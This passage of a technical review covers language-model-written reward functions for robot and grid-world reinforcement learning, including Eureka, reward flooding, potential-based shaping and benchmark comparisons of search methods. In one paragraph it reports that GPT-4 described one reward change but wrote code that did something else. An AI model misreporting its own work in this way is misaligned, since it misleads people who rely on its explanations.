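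On the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The reference reward subtracts the distances between the fingers and the handles, and adds a pouring term once both hands are close enough. Reward reflection showed that the pouring term stayed near zero throughout training. GPT-4 kept all the measurements and changed only their scale. The reward for moving the spout 10 cm closer to the bucket rose from 0.2 points to 1.0, and the reward for moving the right hand's fingers a combined 10 cm closer to the kettle handle fell from 0.1 to about 0.03.

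Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. The kettle example is consistent with this, as is the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues, in which people misjudged how rewards add up over time.

GPT-4's reasoning looks worse in a second example, a task in which two hands throw and catch an object. Reward reflection showed that the rotation component never changed. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part as it was. Its code instead lowered the factor on rotation from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised the factor on distance from 10 to 12.5. Success still rose from 33% to 64%. The edit makes sense in hindsight because the task score checks only the distance, but GPT-4 didn't give that reason. Eureka's explanations could easily mislead someone who reads them to find out why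 a reward works.

### How different are the rewards from human ones?

To find out whether GPT-4 was reproducing rewards it had seen before, Ma and colleagues scored the situations that arose during training with both Eureka's reward and the reference reward, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, even though the resulting policies beat those trained on the reference reward.

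Ma and colleagues take the negative cases as a sign that Eureka can discover principles that run against human intuition, but their printed examples support a more modest reading. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 has a correlation of −0.30 with the reference reward. One of its three terms is the exponential of 20 times the drawer's opening in metres, which is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 at 39 cm, where the task counts as solved. The other two terms can never exceed 1 each. This is a blunt but effective way to make opening the drawer matter more than anything else.

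Another example, for turning an object in a hand, scored 1.45 with a correlation of −0.26. Its orientation term can give the same value to an object exactly on target and to one half a turn away. This is more likely to be a mistake than a design principle, and the rest of the reward and the training procedure probably made up for it.

A low correlation can also exaggerate the difference. Two rewards can give quite different numbers at each step and still favour the same behaviour, for example if one of them adds intermediate rewards that cancel out over time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a measure called EPIC distance, which removes such differences and is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies. On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 from the human-written reference rewards, compared with 0.65 for random ones, so on those tasks at least they favoured broadly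 the same behaviour as the reference rewards. The search improved training, but Eureka's rewards didn't get closer to the reference rewards from round to round, and the closer ones didn't score better.

### Pen spinning

In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen. Ma and colleagues took the existing task of turning a cube in the hand and replaced the cube with a pen, without changing the physics settings. A spinning pattern is a fixed sequence of orientations. When the pen reaches one, the next becomes the target, and one cycle is a full pass through the sequence.

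Eureka trained a policy to spin a pen with a robot hand using curriculum learning, in which a policy practises an easier task first. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to a target orientation, and the policy first trained on random targets. It then trained with the same reward on the targets that make up the spinning pattern. After both stages, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single cycle.

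Eureka supplied the reward, and people chose the two stages of the curriculum and the sequence of orientations. The reward was not enough without the two stages. All three policies used Eureka's reward, so the comparison does not show whether a human-written reward would have worked with the same curriculum.

NVIDIA announced that Eureka had trained a robotic hand to do pen-spinning tricks "for the first time as well as a human can". The paper's claim is narrower and is about a simulated hand. Its pen-spinning experiment compares policies with each other, not with a human.

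### What does "human-level" mean here?

Ma and colleagues call Eureka's reward design human-level, based on a comparison with the rewards published by the researchers who built the benchmarks. Those researchers made serious efforts. For example, the reference reward for pushing blocks still contains several disabled lines of code, apparently left over from earlier attempts. But nobody knows how many versions the researchers tried, or whether they stopped as soon as the task became learnable.

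Eureka tried up to 400 programs per task and chose among them using the same task score that was later used to compare it with the reference rewards. The reference rewards had no matching search. A fairer test would use 400 training runs to adjust the weights in each reference reward, and the kettle example suggests that this could remove much of the difference in scores. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) provides some support for this. In that racing game, changing only the weights improved some of the poor rewards that a language model had written, though it was not always enough.

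The scoring method may also favour Eureka slightly. For every method, Ma and colleagues score each training run by the best of its ten checkpoints, which helps runs more when their performance fluctuates. They observe that training is less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the reference rewards.

Other choices favoured the reference rewards. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' existing RL settings, which other researchers had tuned to make the reference rewards work well, without adjusting them for Eureka. This could be a considerable handicap, since the same reward can do well under one learning procedure and badly under another. Eureka's results also come from five fresh training runs at the end, rather than the run that led to a candidate's selection, which may have been lucky.

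The results show that GPT-4, given a task score, a simulator and several days of computing, can usually find a reward at least as good as the one that comes with the benchmark. On both benchmarks, Eureka's rewards were worse on average than the reference rewards in the first round and surpassed them only after further rounds, so the results don't show that GPT-4 designs rewards as well as an expert at the first attempt.

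Eureka also needs conditions that many robot projects lack. It requires hundreds of training runs, which are practical only in a fast simulator, and the reward program needs access to every quantity it uses, such as the exact position of a fingertip. Ma and colleagues transferred one hopping behaviour to a real quadruped, but they describe that experiment as preliminary.

Somebody has to write the task score, which is easy for a goal like "the drawer is open by 39 cm" and hard for one like "run with a stable gait". For goals that are hard to score, Ma and colleagues replace the task score with the judgement of a person, who watches the robot and describes in words what to change.

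## How do generated rewards go wrong in training?

Eureka's search could tolerate mistakes such as the upside-down spin penalty, but someone who uses a language model's first program has no such protection. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring mistakes in generated reward code and tested whether the model could repair them.

The study's evidence comes mainly from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent turns, steps forward, picks things up and opens doors. The study also includes two simulated reaching tasks and two simulated locomotion tasks to find where its method stops working. It used no physical robots. Mistakes are easy to trace in a grid world, but the percentages may not carry over to robot arms.

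In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote a Python function that calculated the reward after each step. The function could use the environment's own reward, the agent's position, the object it was carrying and a short description of the latest event. It could also store information during an episode (one attempt at the task), which let it give a bonus only once. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, then trained a policy with this reward. The task score was the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task.

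### Three kinds of mistake

Reward flooding occurs when small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these rewards, and it completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

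The model can also get the environment's interface wrong. In MiniGrid, action 0 is "turn left" and action 2 is "move forward". Some generated functions used the wrong numbers, and others relied on information that the environment did not provide.

Interface errors depended heavily on the prompt. Wang and colleagues' first prompt only summarised the interface. When they listed every action and available field, all the rewards they used for training passed an automatic check for invalid action numbers and undocumented fields. The check can't detect a valid number used with the wrong meaning. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models they tested, also produced 29 drafts that failed for other reasons, such as importing forbidden code. The environment code in Eureka's prompt serves the same purpose as Wang and colleagues' list of actions and fields.

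The third mistake is weak shaping, where the bonuses are so small that they hardly guide learning. Wang and colleagues saw this less often and found it hard to distinguish from other causes of failed learning. Their list comes from a qualitative reading of the code, so it gives only a rough idea of how common each mistake is. It also has no category for omissions, such as the missing reach term in Yu and colleagues' drawer task.

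### Why walking in circles pays

Wang and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which makes each step's reward count for 1% less than the one before. An agent that collects 0.02 on every step forever would therefore earn

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

In MiniGrid, reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of less than 1. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) states the formula as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit).

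An agent standing right in front of the goal can earn at most 1.02 by stepping onto it. That total is the goal reward plus one last bonus for moving forward. If the agent keeps walking without stepping onto the goal, it can earn up to 2. The best policy under this reward therefore avoids the goal, however close it is.

In practice the agent earns somewhat less than 2. Turning earns no reward, so an agent that turns on one step in four gets about 1.5. The step limit lowers the total further, but only slightly, because late steps count for very little. With a limit of 324 steps, the circling agent would still earn about 1.44, well above 1.02. A bonus of just over 0.01 per step, though small next to a reward of 1, is enough to make endless walking worth more than reaching the goal.

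The same problem can affect a robot if success ends the episode. The example drawer program gives 5 points for each step with the drawer fully open. If the episode ends as soon as the drawer is fully open, the policy gets those 5 points only once, but it could get 4.95 points on every step by holding the drawer 99% open. Letting the episode continue after success removes this incentive.

### Shaping that cannot pay for loops

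Researchers ran into this problem long before language models wrote rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the same reward repeatedly.

A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher closer to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an added reward of

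F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the idea intuitively: each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Over three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel. If every terminal state has a potential of zero, a finished episode earns a total shaping reward of exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. An agent that never finishes approaches the same total, because discounting shrinks the last potential's contribution towards zero. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best.

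Going around a loop once can still earn some shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but it does not raise the total. If the agent starts in a state with a potential of −1 and the discount is 0.99, going straight to the goal earns a shaping reward of 1. If the agent first steps to a neighbouring state and back, those two steps earn 0.0199. Going to the goal then earns 1, discounted to 0.9801 because it comes two steps later, so the total is still 1. The reward for reaching the goal is also delayed, so the detour lowers the agent's overall return.

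This protection disappears if the reward function rewards progress without penalizing steps away from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a function on two MiniGrid tasks in which the agent has to find a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns about 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever gives a discounted total of 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is again more than the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents learned the task. When the reward used the same distances in potential-based form, 17 of 20 learned it at least partly.

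The proof covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent finds them. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal did not speed up learning. Early in training, 53% of episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Lava ends the episode, so it also has a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Reaching the goal still gave more reward over the whole episode, but early in training the policy had not learned this.

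On the same task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path instead of the straight line raised final success to 93%, from 76% without shaping. On the wall task, however, three of ten agents with a narrower field of view got stuck in loops under this potential and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, but the results did not support it, and the cause remains unknown.

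Generated rewards rarely have the potential-based form. Wang and colleagues did not require it, and neither does Eureka. The proof that this form preserves a task's best policies also applies only to a reward added to an existing one, and Eureka replaces the original reward. Bahrpeyma finds no proof that Eureka or Text2Reward, a similar system, preserves the best policies of the original task, and recommends checking whether the generated code lets a robot gain reward by repeating a cycle of actions.

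One solution is to have the model supply only the potential and let fixed code calculate the reward from it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a VLM and keeps improving the potential during training. Bahrpeyma could not confirm that the guarantee survives these updates, because the method also recalculates rewards for stored past steps. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a version with a language model, but its pilot experiment did not use the shaping and so does not show whether the shaping speeds up learning.

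### Diagnosing and revising a reward

Wang and colleagues leave the form of the reward open and try to detect mistakes from the training results. They first train a trial policy for 500 episodes. If it succeeds less than 95% of the time, a script warns of possible flooding when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, and of possible weak shaping when the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, then writes a new version. After up to three revisions, they train a new policy on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

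In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each. It also gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key, which is almost exactly the break-even point for flooding. The probe policy succeeded in 29% of episodes. Haiku then removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid, which increased success to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses and more rewards for exploring raised it to 78%.

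The final version removed the exploration rewards again and added a penalty for staying still for more than 60 steps. It reached 99% after full training. Part of the improvement may come from the longer training, since the earlier figures are from short probes.

The table shows average success rates over ten runs for six of the nine grid tasks. No method averaged more than 8% on the other three.

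| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | Revised reward | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated rewards helped most where the agent almost never reached the goal by chance and the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. On LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, the first generated reward cut the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision recovered only part of the loss. The small DoorKey task and FourRooms show the same pattern. If an agent can already learn from the sparse reward, shaping adds little and can do harm. Most participants in Booth and colleagues'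 grid-world study added shaping in that situation.

The first generated rewards also varied widely in quality. Wang and colleagues trained ten policies with the same random seed, each on a different reward for DoorKey-8×8, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. The average was near 58%, so a spread that large means most of the rewards either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely. When they trained ten policies on a single reward with different seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

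A more careful test combined five rewards with five training seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance in success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). The estimate fell to 50% on KeyCorridor, 19% on a simulated reaching task and 7% on a hopping robot, though these figures are very uncertain. If the pattern holds, correcting the reward would help less in continuous robot control than in grid worlds, because other factors account for more of the variation.

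### What produces the improvement?

The revised rewards on DoorKey-8×8 came from longer training overall and from a prompt that listed common mistakes, which the prompt for the first rewards did not include. The increase from 58.3% to 97.6% therefore does not measure the value of diagnosis alone.

Longer training explains little of the gain. Policies trained on the first generated reward for the same total number of episodes succeeded only 57.9% of the time.

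The list of mistakes matters much more. When Wang and colleagues gave Haiku only the numerical results and asked for a better reward, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without any warning about the particular reward, raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. This closed about two thirds of the gap to the full method on DoorKey-8×8 and about four fifths on KeyCorridor. The remaining gaps could be due to chance.

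A stricter comparison gave the model the complete interface description and the list of mistakes from the start. Each revised reward began from the same first draft that it was compared with. Wang and colleagues ran this test with three models on two tasks:

| Model | Task | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
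| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The clearest case was Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision improved four of ten runs and left the rest unchanged. Ten runs per row are too few to rule out a useful effect, particularly when some first rewards already work almost perfectly. Still, a good prompt achieves much of what revision appeared to achieve in the first experiment.

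The 86.7% on KeyCorridor also looks high. When Wang and colleagues reran the standard method in smaller experiments of three to five runs each, average success on that task ranged from about 35% to 71%. Results on DoorKey-8×8 varied much less, from 93% to 100%.

Specific warnings may not be needed either. In another test, Haiku wrote two rewards and then two revisions of the better one, guided only by numerical results. This small search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while the diagnostic method averaged 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of model calls and training episodes. These differences could also be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer diagnosis over a small search.

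### False alarms

The flooding detector can wrongly flag progress as a fault. An agent that has learned to pick up the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, may collect more than 0.5 in legitimate bonuses while its success rate is still near zero. This may have happened on KeyCorridor, where turning the detector off raised average success from 71% to 100%. However, each condition had only three runs, and results on this task vary a lot.

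The failure is much clearer in locomotion. The simulated runner and hopper have no success test, so the script always recorded a success rate of zero. Their average reward was around 2,000, above the threshold of 0.5. The detector therefore reported reward hacking after every probe, and in response Haiku removed useful parts of the reward.

On the hopper, the resulting policies scored 525, compared with 882 for policies that trained for the same total time on the simulator's standard reward. Wang and colleagues then replaced the success check with a check for falling or stagnant rewards. This stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable improvement over the first generated reward.

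### Rewards that help only at some stages of training

A reward can be free of these mistakes and still be useful only once the policy has reached a certain level of skill. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE*, on the simulated cabinet-opening task that Eureka also used. They saved a policy at several points in training and made three copies of it each time. They then trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compared the task scores. The three copies started with the same skills, so the comparison tests which reward is most useful to the policy at that point.

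Comparisons at the first checkpoint, after 500 rounds of training, were unreliable because either the winner changed between repeats or its lead was too small to trust. Reliable rankings first appeared after 1,000 rounds, and only when the copies trained for long enough. Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak policy has not yet reached the situations where the rewards differ. For example, a better reward for pulling makes no difference if the robot hasn't found the handle.

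The next experiment switched rewards during training, using a dense reward for the first 50 rounds and then one closer to the actual task. Over eight runs, the average peak score was 0.389, compared with 0.215 for the second reward alone. The final score was 0.163 with the switch and 0.022 without it, so more of the improvement also lasted.

The evidence for this schedule is weak. Results varied so much between runs that the difference in peak scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). In another experiment in the same paper, eight runs that also switched rewards at round 50 had an average peak of only 0.185. The reliability test's rankings also became dependable only much later than round 50, so it is unclear how the test would lead someone to switch then.

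With rewards written by a language model, the benefit depended on the set of candidates. The same schedule raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Using automatic rules to decide when to switch worked less well than the fixed schedule, with average peaks between 0.05 and 0.11. The method didn't help when a task was very easy or very hard. Every schedule reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task.

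These results are a reason for caution about search methods that drop rewards early to save computation, since the best reward for a weak policy may not be the best one later. Eureka is less prone to this problem because it runs training in full. But each run uses a single reward, so the search would miss two rewards that work well only in sequence.

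## Which ways of searching for rewards work best?

Eureka gives the language model the environment's source code, trains a policy with each reward program that runs, ranks the policies by a task score and continues from only the program that produced the best policy. Other researchers have since changed each of these steps, and most report better results than Eureka. These results are hard to compare because the studies use different language models, tasks and amounts of training. BIRD, a benchmark from October 2026, removes most of these differences, and most of the methods perform about equally well on it.

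### Feedback from people

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the source code with a compact outline of the environment, which an expert writes as Python classes. The outline identifies the robot and the objects and lists which of their properties the code can read. The prompt also lists helpful functions and can include a working reward from a similar task. If a program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again. This step cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

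On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those from expert-written rewards. The rewards were generated without search or human feedback, although some prompts included an expert's reward for another task.

In Xie and colleagues' method, a person watches a video of the trained robot and writes what should change. A four-legged robot told to "lie down" ended up upside down, and one comment about its torso corrected this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100%, but only when the first draft of the reward function was already fairly good. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would do.

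### Keeping more than one candidate

Eureka discards losing reward programs, which may still contain useful ideas, so REvolve keeps several small populations of rewards, called islands. The language model creates a new reward by changing one reward or combining two from the same island. The new reward joins the island only if it scores at least the island's average. REvolve is designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People compare pairs of videos, and an Elo rating, the system used in chess, turns their choices into scores. Automated versions use a task score instead.

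RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues, arranges rewards in a tree. Each node holds a program and its training results, and its children are revisions of it. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

Q + λ ( √( 2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child ) + v )

Q reflects the best task scores found in that branch, rescaled from 0 to 1. The two Ns are the visit counts for the parent and the child, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely tried. The term v comes from the language model's rating of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

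Suppose branch A has Q = 1 after eight visits and branch B has Q = 0.4 after one. If we leave out v and set λ = 0.5, A scores 1.38 and B scores 1.47, so the search explores B. Later, when λ has fallen to 0.1, A scores 1.08 and B scores 0.61, so the search returns to A.

At the chosen node, the language model receives one of five instructions: change the reward's structure, change its weights, borrow from the best programs elsewhere in the tree, learn from the history of the branch, or write something deliberately different.

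### Saving training runs and tuning numbers

CARD tests a reward before training with it. The language model writes one reward program per round, and CARD uses it to score stored attempts from earlier rounds. If the program doesn't rank the successful attempts above the failed ones, CARD skips the training. This check could catch reward flooding, for example, because a flooded reward would score a long walk in circles above a short walk to the goal.

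R* treats the structure of a reward and its numbers separately. For a quarter of each batch, it copies a component from one earlier reward into another without calling the language model. The language model also writes critic programs, which compare two stretches of robot behaviour, A and B. R* then adjusts the numbers in the reward until it agrees with the critics as far as possible. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts rewards into preferences:

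P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A earns 2 points and B earns 3, the model gives A a 27% chance of being preferred. If the critics prefer A, R* raises the weights of the terms on which A does better and lowers the other weights.

### Searching without a task score

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task score with the judgement of a vision-language model (VLM). Its system, RDA, first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, the VLM watches videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA selects the policy with the highest average score, and the VLM revises both the subtasks and the reward.

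In one task, a humanoid had to push a box with both hands, but it leaned on the box with its torso instead. The box reached its target, so the attempt would have passed a success test. The VLM gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and described the problem. The revised reward multiplied the points for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned those points.

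On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA's policies succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka's 87%. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's, but its policies followed the instructions more closely, with a rating of 0.70 against 0.47. A second VLM gave those ratings, and this may have favoured RDA because a VLM guides it throughout. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka succeeds more often on some tasks and present closer adherence to instructions as RDA's main contribution.

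*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that needs only a text description of the robot and the goal. The language model itself writes three evaluation programs, each with its own measure of success. Each program selects the policy that scores best on its measure, and the system chooses among these policies by majority vote.

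Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. LEARN-Opt's best run was comparable to or better than Eureka's on most tasks, but both methods did worse on average than the simulator's original reward. For example, a simulated ant ran at a speed of 7.04 with the original reward, 8.07 with the best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards, and 5.30 on average across all ten.

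A user would therefore have to run LEARN-Opt many times and identify the best result. Cardenoso and Caarls identified it using handwritten measures, which LEARN-Opt is meant to make unnecessary. When they supplied those measures during the search, the ant's average rose to 7.01, so a task score is still worth writing if someone can write one.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, which rebuilds 14 published methods as different settings of one program. Methods that share a step use the same code for it, so small programming differences can't affect the comparison. The researchers ran six of the 14: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA.

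Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight programs, so it trained 40 policies, and all methods used the same RL algorithm within each group of tasks. CARD was the exception, with only four training runs per search. The 21 tasks came from four simulated suites:

- MuJoCo, with simple bodies that run, hop or swim
- Meta-World, with a single robot arm
- Assistax, in which a robot helps a person with tasks such as eating or brushing their teeth
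- HumanoidBench, with a humanoid that walks or crawls

REvolve did best on three of the suites and came behind RDA on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. RDA's results were more uneven on Assistax and HumanoidBench, perhaps because a video doesn't show how hard a tool presses on someone's arm.

CARD did worse than the others, as expected with about a tenth of the training, but the gap was smaller than that difference would suggest. It might be a sensible choice when training has to be limited. The researchers ran it only on MuJoCo and Meta-World. Its check on stored attempts worked only on Meta-World, and on MuJoCo the check passed every reward.

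A shared budget also suits some methods better than others. RF-Agent usually runs for 11 rounds but had only five here, so its search tree had less time to grow. REvolve had three islands instead of 13. Outside Meta-World, the methods that rely on a score ranked policies by their total reward under the benchmark's reference reward function. The language model was never shown that function's code, but the search was still guided by a detailed human-written reward, which a new task would not have.

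### Did RF-Agent's advantage carry over?

Gao and colleagues reported that RF-Agent did much better than both Eureka and REvolve. In BIRD, REvolve did better than RF-Agent, and RF-Agent did not consistently beat Eureka.

Two other studies also tested RF-Agent and Eureka while promoting newer methods. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a pool of reusable reward components and went back to the previous pool if a round of changes made things worse. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model three roles: exploring new designs, making small stabilising changes and combining good rewards.

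All three studies report an average normalised score on Isaac Gym tasks, and the cabinet task again inflates this average. The table gives each average with and without that task. The averages without it were calculated from the published results. The results for the two GPT-4o models come from Gao and colleagues' tests, those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from the MLREF study, and those for Qwen3-Max from the R2E study.

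| Language model | Tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All seven | 0.63 | 1.70 | |
| GPT-4o-mini | Without cabinet | 0.83 | 1.25 | |
| GPT-4o | All seven | 2.00 | 2.68 | |
| GPT-4o | Without cabinet | 1.19 | 1.34 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All seven | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 (MLREF) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Without cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 (MLREF) |
| Qwen3-Max | All six | 1.46 | 2.15 | 2.49 (R2E) |
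| Qwen3-Max | Without cabinet | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.36 (R2E) |

Without the cabinet, most of the large gaps become small. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Eureka even scores higher than both newer methods. On ten two-handed tasks in the same study, Eureka averaged 0.664, RF-Agent 0.651 and MLREF 0.708. In the R2E study, RF-Agent still leads Eureka without the cabinet, but by 0.13 instead of 0.69.

RF-Agent's lead was largest with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models. A more elaborate search may make up for a model that writes poor rewards but may add little when the first drafts are good. BIRD's results can't settle this because it used only one strong model to write rewards, and none of its tasks involved a robot hand with many joints.

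### Which design choices help?

The researchers also used BIRD to test individual steps. They took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five searches per combination. They measured each effect by dividing the change in task score by the usual spread of scores on that task. If success rose from 50% to 60% and the usual spread was 20 points, the effect would be 0.5.

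Only four choices clearly helped:

- Keeping the best checkpoint by the policy's own reward. Training can get worse towards the end, so the search keeps the saved version of the policy that collected the most reward under the program it trained on. This doesn't require a task score.
- Summarising the feedback before the language model reads it.
- Ranking candidates by task success.
- Showing the language model the last four turns of the search, so it can see what it has already tried.

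With 30 comparisons at the 95% level, about one choice could look helpful by chance even if none had any effect, so one of the four might be a false positive. Nine tasks are also too few to rule out small benefits from the other 26.

Many of those 26 are prominent features of published methods, such as starting each policy from the previous best one, giving general advice on reward design and keeping a population of 16 candidates. Evolving rewards on two islands didn't clearly help either. REvolve, which uses islands, won the overall comparison, but the islands may not be the reason, because it also differs from Eureka in other ways. In BIRD, for example, its prompt contains a compact outline of the environment, as in Text2Reward, and draws on an archive of past rewards.

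### Why do later rounds add so little?

Most of the improvement in BIRD came early in each search. The researchers suggest this is because a typical reward is a weighted sum, and revisions mostly adjust the weights. If the sum lacks a term for gripping the object, changing the other weights may never produce a grip. RF-Agent's instructions to change the reward's structure or write a different one are meant to prevent such small adjustments.

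A good first round also leaves less for later rounds to improve. If each program had a 20% chance of solving a task, eight programs would give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, and 16 would give 97%. When Opus 5 wrote the rewards, the published methods already had little room to improve on six of the ten Meta-World tasks.

With a total of 80 programs, the number of rounds and how Eureka divided the programs among them made little difference to Eureka. The researchers compared a schedule of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 programs with its reverse, and average success differed by about one percentage point.

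Because Eureka always revises the best reward from the latest round, its performance can also get worse between rounds. Liu and colleagues saw this on a task in which two robot hands throw and catch an object, where Eureka's performance fell sharply after a strong first round. MLREF and R2E both keep good rewards from earlier rounds to prevent such losses. However, BIRD found no clear benefit from always revising the best reward so far or from selecting candidates across all rounds. One reason may be that Eureka saves a copy of its best program, which limits the damage from a bad round.

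### ERA-U and ERA-S

The BIRD researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started with RDA and tested 24 versions on four of the harder Meta-World tasks, mostly changing one thing at a time. The final version, ERA-U, adds five steps to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The search keeps the best checkpoint by the policy's own reward.
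- The VLM scores each policy twice on a continuous scale.
- The VLM sees data on the robot's state as well as the video.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

On the four tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's (95% interval 11 to 32). ERA-S is the same as ERA-U except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the VLM's score, and the researchers did not tune it further.

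Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve. ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but its lead over REvolve was not clear. The order was the same on the tasks the researchers had not used during development. However, older methods had the highest average on seven tasks.

It is harder to say which of the five steps matters. An earlier version without the checkpoint step was only one point ahead of RDA, but it also had about a third of ERA-U's training budget, so ERA-U's further gain could come from the checkpoint step, the larger budget, or both. The checkpoint step has no effect on Assistax, because that suite evaluates a policy only once, at the end of training.

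The development of ERA-U also raises doubts about screening rewards before training. During much of that development, the researchers checked that each new reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. They dropped the check after it rejected none of about 600 programs. Strong models rarely make mistakes this easy to detect, so CARD's stricter check may also catch fewer bad rewards than it did with older models.

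### What do stronger models change?

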